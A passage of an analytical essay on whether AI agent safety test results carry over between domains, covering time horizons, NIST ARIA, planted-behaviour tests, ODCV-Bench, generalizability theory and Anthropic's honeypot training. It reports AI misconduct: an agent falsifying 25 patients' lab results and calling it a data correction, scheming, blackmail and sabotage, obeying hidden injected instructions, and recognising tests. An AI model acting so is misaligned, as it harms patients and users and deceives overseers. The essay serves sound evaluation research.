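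Growth rates don't always match either. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate it would grow by a factor of about 2.3 over two years, compared with 64 for a horizon that doubles every four months. For questions about videos, the horizon was not a sensible measure, because a video's length was a poor guide to its difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and still managed 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

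METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but its sample favours domains that suit AI. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks barely test the skills these jobs require. METR also thinks it plausible that people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would leave domains with slow progress out of the comparison.

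One of the main researchers behind the time horizon added further caveats in a January 2026 note for METR. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To show how horizons differ between domains, the researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. The software measurements have since reached the limits of what the tasks can measure, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

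A trend measured in one domain may hold in another even if the level does not. But METR's evidence for this concerns capability, and safety may behave differently. A time horizon reflects how often an agent finishes a job, and an agent may finish even if it deletes a colleague's files along the way. The horizon is also the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, whereas safety claims are usually about rare events. The January note estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. If each new version of the software firm's agent does half as much harm in the office as the last, the firm should not assume the same improvement in hospital work, though it has a reason to check for it.

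### Television spoilers instead of secrets

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme relies on stand-in scenarios. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that NIST will not test applications with personally identifying information, but can test whether a language model filters out information about fictional characters. The scenario leaves out the sensitive content but keeps the actions people would use to obtain it.

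ARIA's pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, an application has to talk knowledgeably about a television series without revealing what happens after a given episode, which stands in for protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, the application has to respect a user's allergies, diet and preferences, which stands in for avoiding harmful bias and other risks of tailoring content to people. Pathfinder involves planning a trip and stands in for the risk that a model will confidently state something false.

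Each application went through three levels of testing. Model testing used scripted prompts to check that the application worked as claimed. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they might in ordinary life. In one scripted conversation, the application was not allowed to reveal anything about the comedy *Friends* beyond episode 22 of season 4, and was then asked about two characters' love interests. An application also broke the rules if it withheld permitted information, so it could not pass by refusing to answer.

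Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. Annotators then assessed 508 dialogues. The calibrated annotations that NIST (2025) published contain 49 violations and 218 cases without one. The uncalibrated annotations contain 185 violations, 445 cases without one and 111 in which the annotator could not tell. Even a harmless problem can therefore be hard to grade. These counts are not a failure rate for any one application, because they combine different applications and tasks and include deliberate attacks.

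NIST also published example scores for three applications, on a scale up to 10 where higher means riskier. Based on the annotators' labels alone, one meal planner scored 6.30 on the scripted prompts, 3.74 under attack and 3.56 with ordinary users. One application in the TV scenario scored 2.29, 3.75 and 3.58, in the same order. NIST warns that comparing the applications is meaningless because each did a different task. But the scores for each application show how much the method of testing can matter within a single domain. Scripted prompts made the meal planner look much riskier than human testers did, and made the TV application look much safer. There were only eight scripted prompts for meals and three for television, so the choice of prompts may explain much of the difference.

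Withholding spoilers for *Friends* is in some ways like protecting a firm's secrets. Schwartz and colleagues require an application to protect later episodes against indirect as well as direct requests, and in the study by Shapira and colleagues, an indirect request obtained the Social Security number. A spoiler test can reveal whether an application has a general weakness to indirect requests.

Spoilers also differ in important ways from the information they stand in for. In the 2024 plan, TV Spoilers approximates the risk of access to dangerous information, such as information about dangerous biological materials. NIST's later instructions to red teamers also included private and proprietary information. The same scores are unlikely to be equally good evidence about all of these. A language model may have learned both the plot of *Friends* and some dangerous biology in training, whereas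 a customer's address is more likely to be in a file that an agent opens while it works. Developers also train models to refuse requests for help with weapons but have little reason to train them to withhold spoilers, so spoiler leaks could exaggerate the risk of dangerous leaks. The scores could also understate the risk, because someone who wants valuable information may try much harder than a tester who wants a spoiler.

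NIST does not present ARIA as proof that an application is safe, and its *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that both generalizable and context-specific evaluations are important. The pilot team chose harms that could occur in many sectors, and later versions are meant to let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own risk tolerance. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

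### Grading the developers instead of the system

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposes using harmless problems to grade developers and their tools rather than a particular AI system. He argues that safety is hard to measure because an AI system's behaviour can look good without being good, and because testers can't place a system in some dangerous situations without running the risk they want to assess. They can, however, give developers an analogous problem with a known answer and see whether their methods solve it. Aerospace engineers similarly test rocket parts in pressure chambers before launch.

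In one of his examples, about hidden deception, one team plants a secret behaviour in a model and another team has to find it with its usual tools. Another example concerns honesty on questions too difficult for any human to check. Developers could train a model to be honest on questions a ten-year-old can answer, then see whether it stays honest on questions that require a doctorate. To test an oversight process, they could train a model to delete a file without getting caught. The overseers would not know about the test, but a few developers would, and they could check whether the file was gone.

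Clymer suggests that regulators could use such tests to decide when a laboratory may deploy a model. The tests would have to be hard to game. He cites a competition on finding planted behaviours, in which one method did well by searching for simple triggers because most of the planted triggers were simple. This did not bring anyone much closer to detecting a deceptive model. The tests should also vary in every respect that doesn't matter to the analogy. If the aim is to generalise from easy questions to hard ones, developers should test this across many subjects, just as a medical trial gives a better estimate when it includes different kinds of patients.

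The main advantage of these tests is that someone knows the right answer, whereas no one does when testers check whether a real system is deceiving people. This makes failure informative, since a laboratory that can't find a behaviour another team planted has little basis for promising that it would find one that arose by accident. Success is harder to interpret, because a behaviour that arises in ordinary training may leave different traces in the model from one planted on purpose.

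### The extrapolator's circle

NIST's scenarios and Clymer's tests both depend on an analogy, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish the analogy without already knowing the answer. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains it with a causal chain. Suppose that *X* causes *Y* through *Z* in one population. Before applying this finding to a second population, researchers would want to know that *X* affects *Z* and *Z* affects *Y* there too. But if they knew both, they would already know that *X* causes *Y* there, and the first study would be redundant.

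To show that spoiler leaks predict leaks of dangerous biological information, a tester would apparently have to measure the dangerous leaks, and a tester who could do that would not need the spoilers. Similarly, to show that planted deception resembles natural deception, developers would need confirmed examples of natural deception, but they are developing their tools because they have no reliable way to find any.

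One possible solution is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott points out that this assumption has the absurd effect of making extrapolation easiest to justify for people who know almost nothing about either setting, because they will know of few differences between them.

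Steel's own answer is to compare only some stages of the process. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the population they can study, then compare it with the target's at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. The most useful stages are late ones that every effect has to pass through, because earlier differences should show up there too.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice, and nobody could ethically run a trial on people. Researchers knew that the way a body processes a substance often determines whether it causes cancer, so they compared how the three species process aflatoxin. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans on this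 question, and researchers could conclude this without tracing the whole path from poison to tumour in a human body.

Testers could do something similar with spoilers and secrets. To protect information, an application's model has to recognise requests that touch on it and decline to answer them, and a separate filter may check the reply before the user sees it. Every answer must pass through the filter, so testers could send it invented patient records and see whether it stops them. They could also safely test the model on dangerous biology by asking it to sort requests into permitted and forbidden ones without answering any. If it sorts these as reliably as requests for spoilers, testers can rule out one likely source of difference between the two domains. If it doesn't, the spoiler scores are a poor guide to dangerous biology.

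Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method works for the predictions that policymakers usually need. In the aflatoxin case, researchers were trying to explain why some people who had eaten contaminated food had developed liver cancer. A government considering a new policy has to predict effects that don't yet exist in its own population. The late stages of the process have therefore left no traces to compare, at least in the statistical data that economists prefer. Khosrowi suggests that qualitative evidence might help.

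A hospital that has not yet deployed an agent is in the same position as that government. Unlike the government, it has the important advantage of being able to test beforehand, by running the same model on invented patients as often as it likes. But it is harder for the hospital to use Steel's method, which starts from a known mechanism. Biologists could identify the phase of metabolism that made the difference between mice and rats. Testers can log what an agent reads and which tools it uses, but they mostly have to infer why it chose one action over another.

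Some direct testing in the target domain may also be possible. A reader of Clymer's proposal suggested a design for studying whether language models could guide untrained people through dangerous laboratory work. A large group would follow a complicated but safe procedure of about the same difficulty, and a small, carefully screened and supervised group would follow the dangerous one. Researchers could use the small group's results to check the stand-in, which would be much cheaper and less risky than testing everyone on the real procedure.

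For the agent with 1,000 clean office tasks, it makes sense to compare how it handles missing information in each domain. The office logs may show that it asks for a missing account number before it pays an invoice. The software firm could then give it invented patients with no recorded weight and ask it to order a medicine whose dose depends on weight. If the agent asks for the weight, the office record becomes somewhat more relevant to the hospital, though it still provides no error rate for dosing. If the agent guesses, the hospital has good reason to set the office record aside before involving any real patient.

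## Measuring how much results change from one setting to another

If the software firm's agent asks for a missing account number in the office but guesses a missing weight in the hospital, the firm has learned that this change of setting matters. To find out how much such changes matter in general, testers have to run the same systems in several settings and compare the results, which can differ greatly even between settings that look almost identical.

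*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 simulated workplace tasks in which an agent has a target to meet and rules that may stand in its way. In one task, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One model, Minimax-M2.7, overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as a data quality correction. Four language models rate the severity of each run from 0 to 5, but none rates its own runs. A median rating of 3 or more counts as misconduct. Across the 12 models tested, misconduct rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

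In two of the scenarios, the agent has nearly the same task, which is to analyse experimental data, check whether the results pass a statistical threshold and write a report. The models committed misconduct in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for the renewal of a research grant. Each model attempted two versions of every scenario, so these percentages probably represent 16 of 24 runs and 1 of 22. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% intervals are about 47% to 82% and 1% to 22%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

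A tester who ran only the grant scenario might have told universities that these models report data honestly. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may be responding to the institutional framing, such as differences in accountability or in what the role seems to require. Comparing the scenarios can't confirm this, because their files, scripts and instructions also differ.

A model's overall score does not show such gaps. It also depends on the mix of scenarios. Since 19 of the 40 concern health care and drug trials, a bank would need to do at least some reweighting before it could learn much from the average.

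### Changing one feature at a time

A tester could find out whether the framing caused the gap by changing only the report's purpose in the journal scenario and keeping the data, threshold and scripts the same. If misconduct falls from 67% to around 5%, the framing is responsible. If it stays high, the tester can restore the original wording, swap in the data files from the grant scenario, and continue swapping one element at a time until the rate changes.

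ODCV-Bench includes one controlled change. Every scenario comes in two versions with the same files and tools. In the "mandated" version, the user tells the agent it must ensure a certain result, such as statistical significance. In the "incentivized" version, the user only mentions what is at stake, for example that passing the checking script means a good chance of acceptance.

On average, it made little difference whether the user demanded the result or only offered an incentive for it. In the 473 cases where a model completed both versions, it committed misconduct in 34% of the mandated runs and 29% of the incentivized ones. But the verdict differed between the two versions in 80 cases. In 50 of these the model misbehaved only in the mandated version, and in 30 only in the incentivized one, so the totals differ by just 20. Some of the 80 changes may be chance, since each model ran each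 version only once. Repeating the unchanged scenario several times would show how often the verdict changes by chance.

Sometimes a single feature of the setting accounts for almost all of a result. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents scheme. In that benchmark, removing one of the agent's tools cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

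It can be hard to change only one thing between settings. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same safety questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds. In one, map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers. This lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points on average. However, this scaffold often changed the format of the question too, because most questions were multiple choice and the answer options tended to get lost when the model split them. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had visible options at the start, but at most five inputs at any later worker position still did.

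Results can also differ considerably between question formats. In a separate experiment, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of matched questions. Models avoided sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. On a test for social bias, 94.3% of multiple-choice answers and 99.2% of open-ended ones were safe. The scoring method also differed, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the measurement as a whole and not to any change in how safe the models are.

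Changing one feature at a time also misses effects that depend on a combination of features. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average across models barely changed. A tester who tried the scaffold with only one of these models would have predicted the wrong direction for the other.

The remedy is to test combinations of features. Two framings and two sets of data files make four versions of the research scenario, and running all four would show whether the framing matters only with certain data. Each further feature with two settings doubles the number of versions, so five such features require 32. It is usually more practical to change one feature at a time first and then test combinations of the few that made a difference.

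### Four benchmarks, four rankings

When a buyer chooses between agents, the exact failure rates may matter less than which agent is safer. Li and colleagues collected results for 12 models on four benchmarks to check whether the models' safety ranking stays the same. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks rules to meet a target. The table gives scores for five of the models, from 0 to 1, where higher means less safe.

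| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench and tied for the worst on AgentDojo.

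Li and colleagues summarise the agreement between the four rankings with a statistic called Kendall's *W*. To calculate it, a tester ranks the models on each benchmark, starting with 1 for the safest, and adds up each model's ranks. Eleven of the models had results on all four benchmarks. If the benchmarks agreed completely, the safest model would have a total of 4 and the least safe a total of 44. If the rankings had nothing in common, most totals would lie nearer the average of 24. The formula compares the actual spread of the totals with the widest possible spread:

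*W* = 12 *Q* / (*m*² (*n*³ − *n*))

Here *m* is the number of benchmarks, *n* is the number of models, and *Q* is the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average. For four benchmarks and 11 models, *Q* is 1,760 and *W* is 1 when agreement is complete. If every model has the same total, both are 0.

The result was *W* = 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), meaning that random rankings would produce a *W* at least as high about 94% of the time. With four benchmarks, random rankings give an average *W* of 0.25 because some models rank high or low several times by luck. These four benchmarks therefore agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Ten of the 11 models tied at zero on InjecAgent. If tied models share a rank and we apply the usual correction, the published scores give a *W* of about 0.19, which is still below the average for random rankings.

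The check is small, and the models score nearly the same on InjecAgent, so it could have missed moderate agreement. Even if the disagreement is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that any of the benchmarks is unreliable, because they test different risks. Li and colleagues describe the models that failed every AgentDojo test as highly capable agents that follow all instructions, including malicious ones. Such an agent could be fooled by instructions hidden in the data it reads and still refuse a user who openly asks for something harmful.

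Some evidence suggests that rankings are more stable when testers change the domain but keep the risk the same. AgentDojo tests models with malicious instructions hidden in several simulated workspaces. Across four of them (banking, the chat program Slack, travel and general office work), the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order. Without ties, a correlation of 0.76 would mean that for about 88% of pairs of models, the same model is safer in both workspaces. The correlation was only about 0.38 in a fifth workspace, though just five models had completed it.

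The software firm therefore needs to specify the risk on which its agent is "safer than a rival's agent" before anyone can ask how widely that claim holds. If the firm has shown that its agent is better at ignoring hidden instructions in office mail, the agent may well be better at this in a travel agency too. The firm has no similar reason to expect that the agent is better at following rules under pressure.

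### Generalizability theory

Rankings discard the size of the differences, and *W* can't tell a tester whether to add more tasks or more domains. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, can do both. It divides the variation in test scores according to its source. Suppose that testers run several agents in several domains, with a number of tasks in each. In the simplest version, the scores vary for four reasons:

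- **System:** some agents fail more often than others, whatever the domain.
- **Domain:** some domains cause more failures for every agent.
- **Interaction:** an agent may do unusually well or badly in a particular domain, compared with what its own average and the domain's average would predict.
- **Residual:** everything else, including luck and how a particular agent happens to fare on a particular task.

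For example, suppose agent A fails in 2% of office tasks and 6% of clinical tasks, and agent B fails in 4% and 8%. B's failure rate is two percentage points higher than A's in both domains, and both agents' rates are four points higher in the clinic, so there is no interaction. If B instead failed in 4% of clinical tasks, A would be safer in the office but B safer in the clinic. Anyone who used the office test to choose an agent for the clinic would then choose the wrong one, however many tasks the test contained.

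If the tester uses *d* domains with *t* tasks in each, the generalizability coefficient, or the share of variation due to lasting differences between systems, is

*G* = *S* / (*S* + *I*/*d* + *R*/(*d* × *t*))

where *S* is the variance between systems, *I* is the variance of the interaction and *R* is the residual variance for a single task. The variance between domains does not appear, because a domain that is harder for every agent leaves their order unchanged, provided that all the agents take the same tests. The coefficient also has a practical meaning. If the testers repeated the whole exercise with new domains and new tasks of the same kinds, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of about *G*.

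Suppose the system variance is 1, the interaction variance is 1.5 and the residual variance is 3.29, all on the log-odds scale, which suits pass-or-fail results. An agent whose log-odds of failure are 1 above average has 2.7 times the average agent's odds of failure, so if the average agent fails in 10% of tasks, this one fails in about 23%. The residual variance of 3.29 is π²/3, the chance variation that the standard model assumes for each pass or fail.

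If the testers spend 900 tasks on one domain, the coefficient is

1 / (1 + 1.5 + 3.29/900) = 0.40

If they divide the same 900 tasks equally between nine domains, it is

1 / (1 + 1.5/9 + 3.29/900) = 0.85

The table adds some other designs with the same variances.

| Domains | Tasks in each | Total tasks | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 450 | 900 | 0.57 |
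| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 0.85 |

Adding tasks reduces only the residual term, which is already negligible with 900 tasks. The interaction term stays at 1.5 until the testers add another domain, so the coefficient cannot exceed 1/2.5, or 0.40, however many office tasks they use. With these variances, one task in each of nine domains would rank the agents more reliably than 9,000 tasks in one domain.

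If the interaction variance were zero, one domain would be enough. But a tester with only one domain can't find out whether it is zero, because a difference between two agents that holds across domains looks the same in the data as one that exists only in that domain. In the example, this tester would attribute the whole 2.5 to the systems and calculate a coefficient of 0.999, which would be correct for new office tasks but far too high for other domains.

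The coefficient can be high even if the tests don't measure safety. Scores in nine domains could all depend on the same irrelevant habit, such as giving short answers, which would make the ranking very stable. The coefficient can also be low when the agents are safe. If every agent on the market were equally safe, the variance between systems would be zero and so would the coefficient, even if the tests were excellent.

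The formula also treats the domains as a random sample from some larger set, so the coefficient applies only to that set. Testing on nine kinds of office work could give a high coefficient for office work in general, but it would not be evidence about hospitals.

### Many benchmarks and 54 models

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 29,923 runs of AI agents from a public leaderboard. The runs cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks in areas such as web browsing, scientific programming and airline customer service. The outcome was whether the agent completed the task, so the results concern capability, not safety.

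Because many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were missing, Hardy and colleagues estimated the variances with a statistical model and projected how reliable various designs would be. For ranking models across different kinds of tasks, the projected coefficient was about 0.44 if all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same number of tasks were spread across all nine.

The gain is smaller than in the worked example because models performed more consistently across benchmarks. The estimated variance was about 0.61 between models and about 0.27 for the interaction between model and benchmark. A further 0.30 came from cases where a model did unusually well or badly with a particular scaffold on a particular benchmark. Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks reduces the last two components, but not the remaining 0.13, which comes from models working better with one scaffold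 than another on every benchmark. Only testing with more scaffolds reduces that part.

A tester therefore has to decide whether the claim concerns a model or a complete agent. Within single benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues obtained coefficients of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the coefficients for models by at most 0.10. The software firm sells a complete agent, so the higher range is more relevant to it, as long as the hospital keeps the same scaffold. But these coefficients describe new tasks from the same benchmark and, like the 0.999 in the worked example, provide no assurance about a new domain.

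Coefficients for rankings also overstate how reliably a test measures the failure rate itself. If one domain is harder than another for every agent, the agents' order stays the same but their failure rates change, so the variance between domains has to go back into the formula. In the leaderboard data that variance was about 6.0, ten times the variance between models. Adding a domain variance of 6 to the worked example would reduce the coefficient for nine domains from 0.85 to 0.54. Hardy and colleagues also report much lower reliability for scores than for rankings on all nine benchmarks. A hospital that wants to know how many harmful orders to expect would learn little from a stable ranking of agents.

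Spreading the tasks across benchmarks can also save money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, and the researchers project that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a coefficient of about 0.71 for $8,144. This assumes the benchmarks already exist. A firm with only a simulated office would also have to pay for the other environments.

The figures for capability may not apply to safety. An agent's ability to complete tasks may depend on general skills that it uses everywhere, whereas its misconduct may depend on details such as who will read the report. The interaction could then be larger for safety. But a model trained to ask before doing anything irreversible might do so everywhere, which would make the interaction smaller. Settling this would require repeating the analysis with safety outcomes and a similar number of models.

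### Sixty thousand evaluations of safety

Gringras made the closest attempt, scoring 60,112 answers from six models. Each model answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through the three scaffolds. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The coefficient for a single overall safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

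The interval is wide because the calculation used only five models. Gringras had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro because it had no valid sycophancy results. The thousands of answers from each model estimate that model's performance precisely, but the coefficient depends on how much models differ from one another, and five models are too few to estimate that well. Asking the same five another 60,000 questions would hardly narrow the interval. Even if we knew the lasting safety of each of the five exactly, and such values followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance between models would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 54 models, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.5 times the estimate.

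The estimate also depends on which data are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and it was zero before Gringras excluded some faulty records. A method that handles the missing results, and so includes all six models, gives 0.37. The intervals for all three estimates include zero and extend to at least 0.75.

The interval is too wide to show that one overall safety score is reliable enough for deciding whether to release a model, and Gringras advises against using one this way. It is also too wide to show that safety fails to generalize, because the data are compatible with a coefficient of 0.8. For the same reason, comparing 0.251 with the leaderboard figures of 0.44 and 0.75 doesn't show that safety carries over less well than capability. Gringras projects that eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51, but this projection is based on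 the same uncertain variances, so it is at least as uncertain.

Even a precise low coefficient could mean either that models' safety varies by domain or that the benchmarks measure different safety properties. The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest part of the variation that affects rankings, at about 59%. But Gringras's four benchmarks differ in what they count as safe, as AgentHarm and AgentDojo do, so part of this interaction may reflect models that are truthful and also sycophantic. Measuring how far one safety property carries over between domains requires keeping the property the same and changing only the domain. AgentDojo's workspaces are closer to this design than the four benchmarks are.

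In the study, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the total variation in outcomes, but for DeepSeek V3.2 on the truthfulness questions, the best and worst of the four ways of running the model differed by 47.5 percentage points. A hospital will use one model with one scaffold, so the average effect over many combinations may be a poor guide to the effect in its own case.

### The same scenarios in two laboratories

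So far, each comparison has used tests that a single team built. Two teams that start from the same description of a scenario may still build different tests, and their results may differ for reasons that neither team noticed. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea designed a joint evaluation to look for such differences and published it in June 2026.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 routine tasks in which nobody is trying to trick the agent. In one, an agent helps two new employees take over from colleagues who are leaving. The departing colleagues' files contain both handover notes and sensitive information, and the agent should pass on only the notes. Other tasks involve refunds, technical support, flight bookings and a company's code. The institutes agreed on the scenarios, the main features of the scaffold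 and the marking criteria, and each then built its own version of the test environment.

A language model played the user in both versions, but the agent communicated with it differently. In the Korean version, the agent had a tool for asking the user a question and had to decide when to use it. In the Singaporean version, the software relayed messages between the agent and the user. An agent might ask more questions because it has a tool for asking them, or fewer because it has to choose to stop working and ask. The software firm would need to know about this difference before drawing conclusions from whether its agent asks for a patient's weight.

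None of the three agents evaluated was both fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Agents often completed a task but read information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. The reviewers also saw signs that agents recognised they were in a simulation, which is known as evaluation awareness.

The institutes deliberately kept the differences between their environments, so if an agent leaks the same password in both versions, the leak is unlikely to be a quirk of one team's software. Disagreement between the versions is harder to interpret because any of several differences could be responsible. Researchers could then make the two versions alike one feature at a time until the results matched. In generalizability theory, the testing team would count as another source of variation, one that can interact with the agents, but two teams and three agents are far too few to estimate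 these effects well.

The scoring method also accounts for agents that fail before reaching a risky step, a problem that affects any comparison between domains. For each task, the institutes wrote between five and 15 yes-or-no criteria for safety and correctness, such as whether the agent kept someone's health information out of an email. An agent that never sends the email can't leak the information, so the criterion becomes "not applicable" instead of a pass. Baek and colleagues exclude these cases from the safety percentage but report their number, because an agent that fails early in most tasks could receive a high safety score based on the few risky steps it reached.

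A difference in failure rates between domains could easily mislead the software firm. Suppose that its agent leaks information in 4% of tasks in the simulated office and 1% in a simulated hospital. The agent may be more careful with medical records. Or it may often fail to operate the hospital's software, so that it sends messages only a quarter as often as in the office. Its leak rate per message would then be the same in both places, and the number of leaks would rise once someone fixed the software. Before comparing failure rates between domains, the firm should count how often the agent had a chance to fail.

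### Measuring variation when the agent rarely fails

The firm has one agent to sell, so it is unlikely to run dozens of rival agents to calculate a coefficient. It could still run its own agent in several domains and report each result separately. If the failure rates were 2%, 3% and 15%, the hospital would know that the average of about 7% is a poor prediction for any one setting.

With the variances from the worked example, such differences would be common. The difference between an agent's log-odds of failure in two equally difficult domains would have a variance of 2 × 1.5, or a standard deviation of about 1.7. In 95% of cases, the two odds of failure would be within a factor of 30 of each other. An agent that fails in 0.3% of office tasks could plausibly fail in 8% of tasks in another domain, or in 0.01%. Those variances are invented, and the firm would have to estimate real ones from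 its own tests.

A clean record makes it hard to measure how much results change from one domain to another. If the agent completes 1,000 tasks in each of six domains without doing any harm, the observed rate of harm is zero in all six, and the results don't show how the true rates vary. One domain could have a true rate of 1 in 100,000 and another a rate of 1 in 1,000, and six clean records would still be quite likely.

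Testers can avoid this problem by measuring something that happens more often. They can put the agent under pressure, as in ODCV-Bench, where most models misbehave often enough to reveal differences between scenarios. Or they can record a habit that should prevent harm, such as asking for missing information before acting. If the firm's agent asks in 95% of office tasks and 40% of clinical ones, the hospital learns that the setting matters without waiting for a harmful order. If it asks in about 95% of cases in all six domains, that is some evidence of a lasting tendency. The firm would still have to show that asking prevents the harms the hospital is worried about, since an agent can ask for a patient's weight and still miscalculate the dose.

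## Checking that a good score does not come from the test itself

A low failure rate is reassuring only if the agent avoided harm for reasons that will still apply outside the test. There are at least three less reassuring explanations for why the software firm's agent completed 1,000 office tasks without causing harm. The developer may have trained the agent on very similar tests. The agent may have recognised the test and behaved better as a result. Or it may have taken a shortcut that graders could not see in the final result, such as looking up an answer. Another thousand office tasks would not rule out any of these explanations, because each could produce the same result again.

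### Training close to the test

After the blackmail study, Anthropic tried several ways of training the behaviour out of its models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how well they worked. The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, which could not have read about the scenario because its original training text predates the study. The researchers scored each version of the model on three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt an agent to reach its goal by unethical means, in this case blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

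The researchers first trained the assistant on scenarios with the same structure as the test. They collected about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), in which the assistant had an opportunity to misbehave but did not. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15%.

The researchers then changed the quality of the answers by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about its uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training. The new transcripts contained the same good behaviour, but with more of the ethical reasoning behind it. Training on them cut misconduct to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

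The training did not bring the same improvement in Anthropic's automated audits, which look for misconduct in a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

The researchers' best training data was very different from the test. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model has no tools and no temptation of its own. Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on the 85 million tokens of honeypots and did better on the audits. The result also depended on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misconduct was 19%.

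Two versions of the same model could therefore have nearly identical honeypot scores but behave differently elsewhere, and a buyer who saw only the scores could not tell them apart.

Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate is near zero, but it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots without training on similar scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the two released models differ in many other ways.

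The original failure was itself a case of safety not carrying over between domains. Kutasov and colleagues now think that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations brought a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools. In the sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more often when the story called the AI something other than Claude. A hospital that gives its agent a different name might want to test it under that name.

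One weakness of the research is that the researchers used the honeypots to help choose between many versions of the training data. Even if the data contains no honeypots, picking the version with the best honeypot score favours data that happens to suit those scenarios. The audits provide some protection against this. Kutasov and colleagues also say that Opus 4.5's 0% describes its performance on the current tests and does not guarantee safety in every situation.

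### New failures in other simulations

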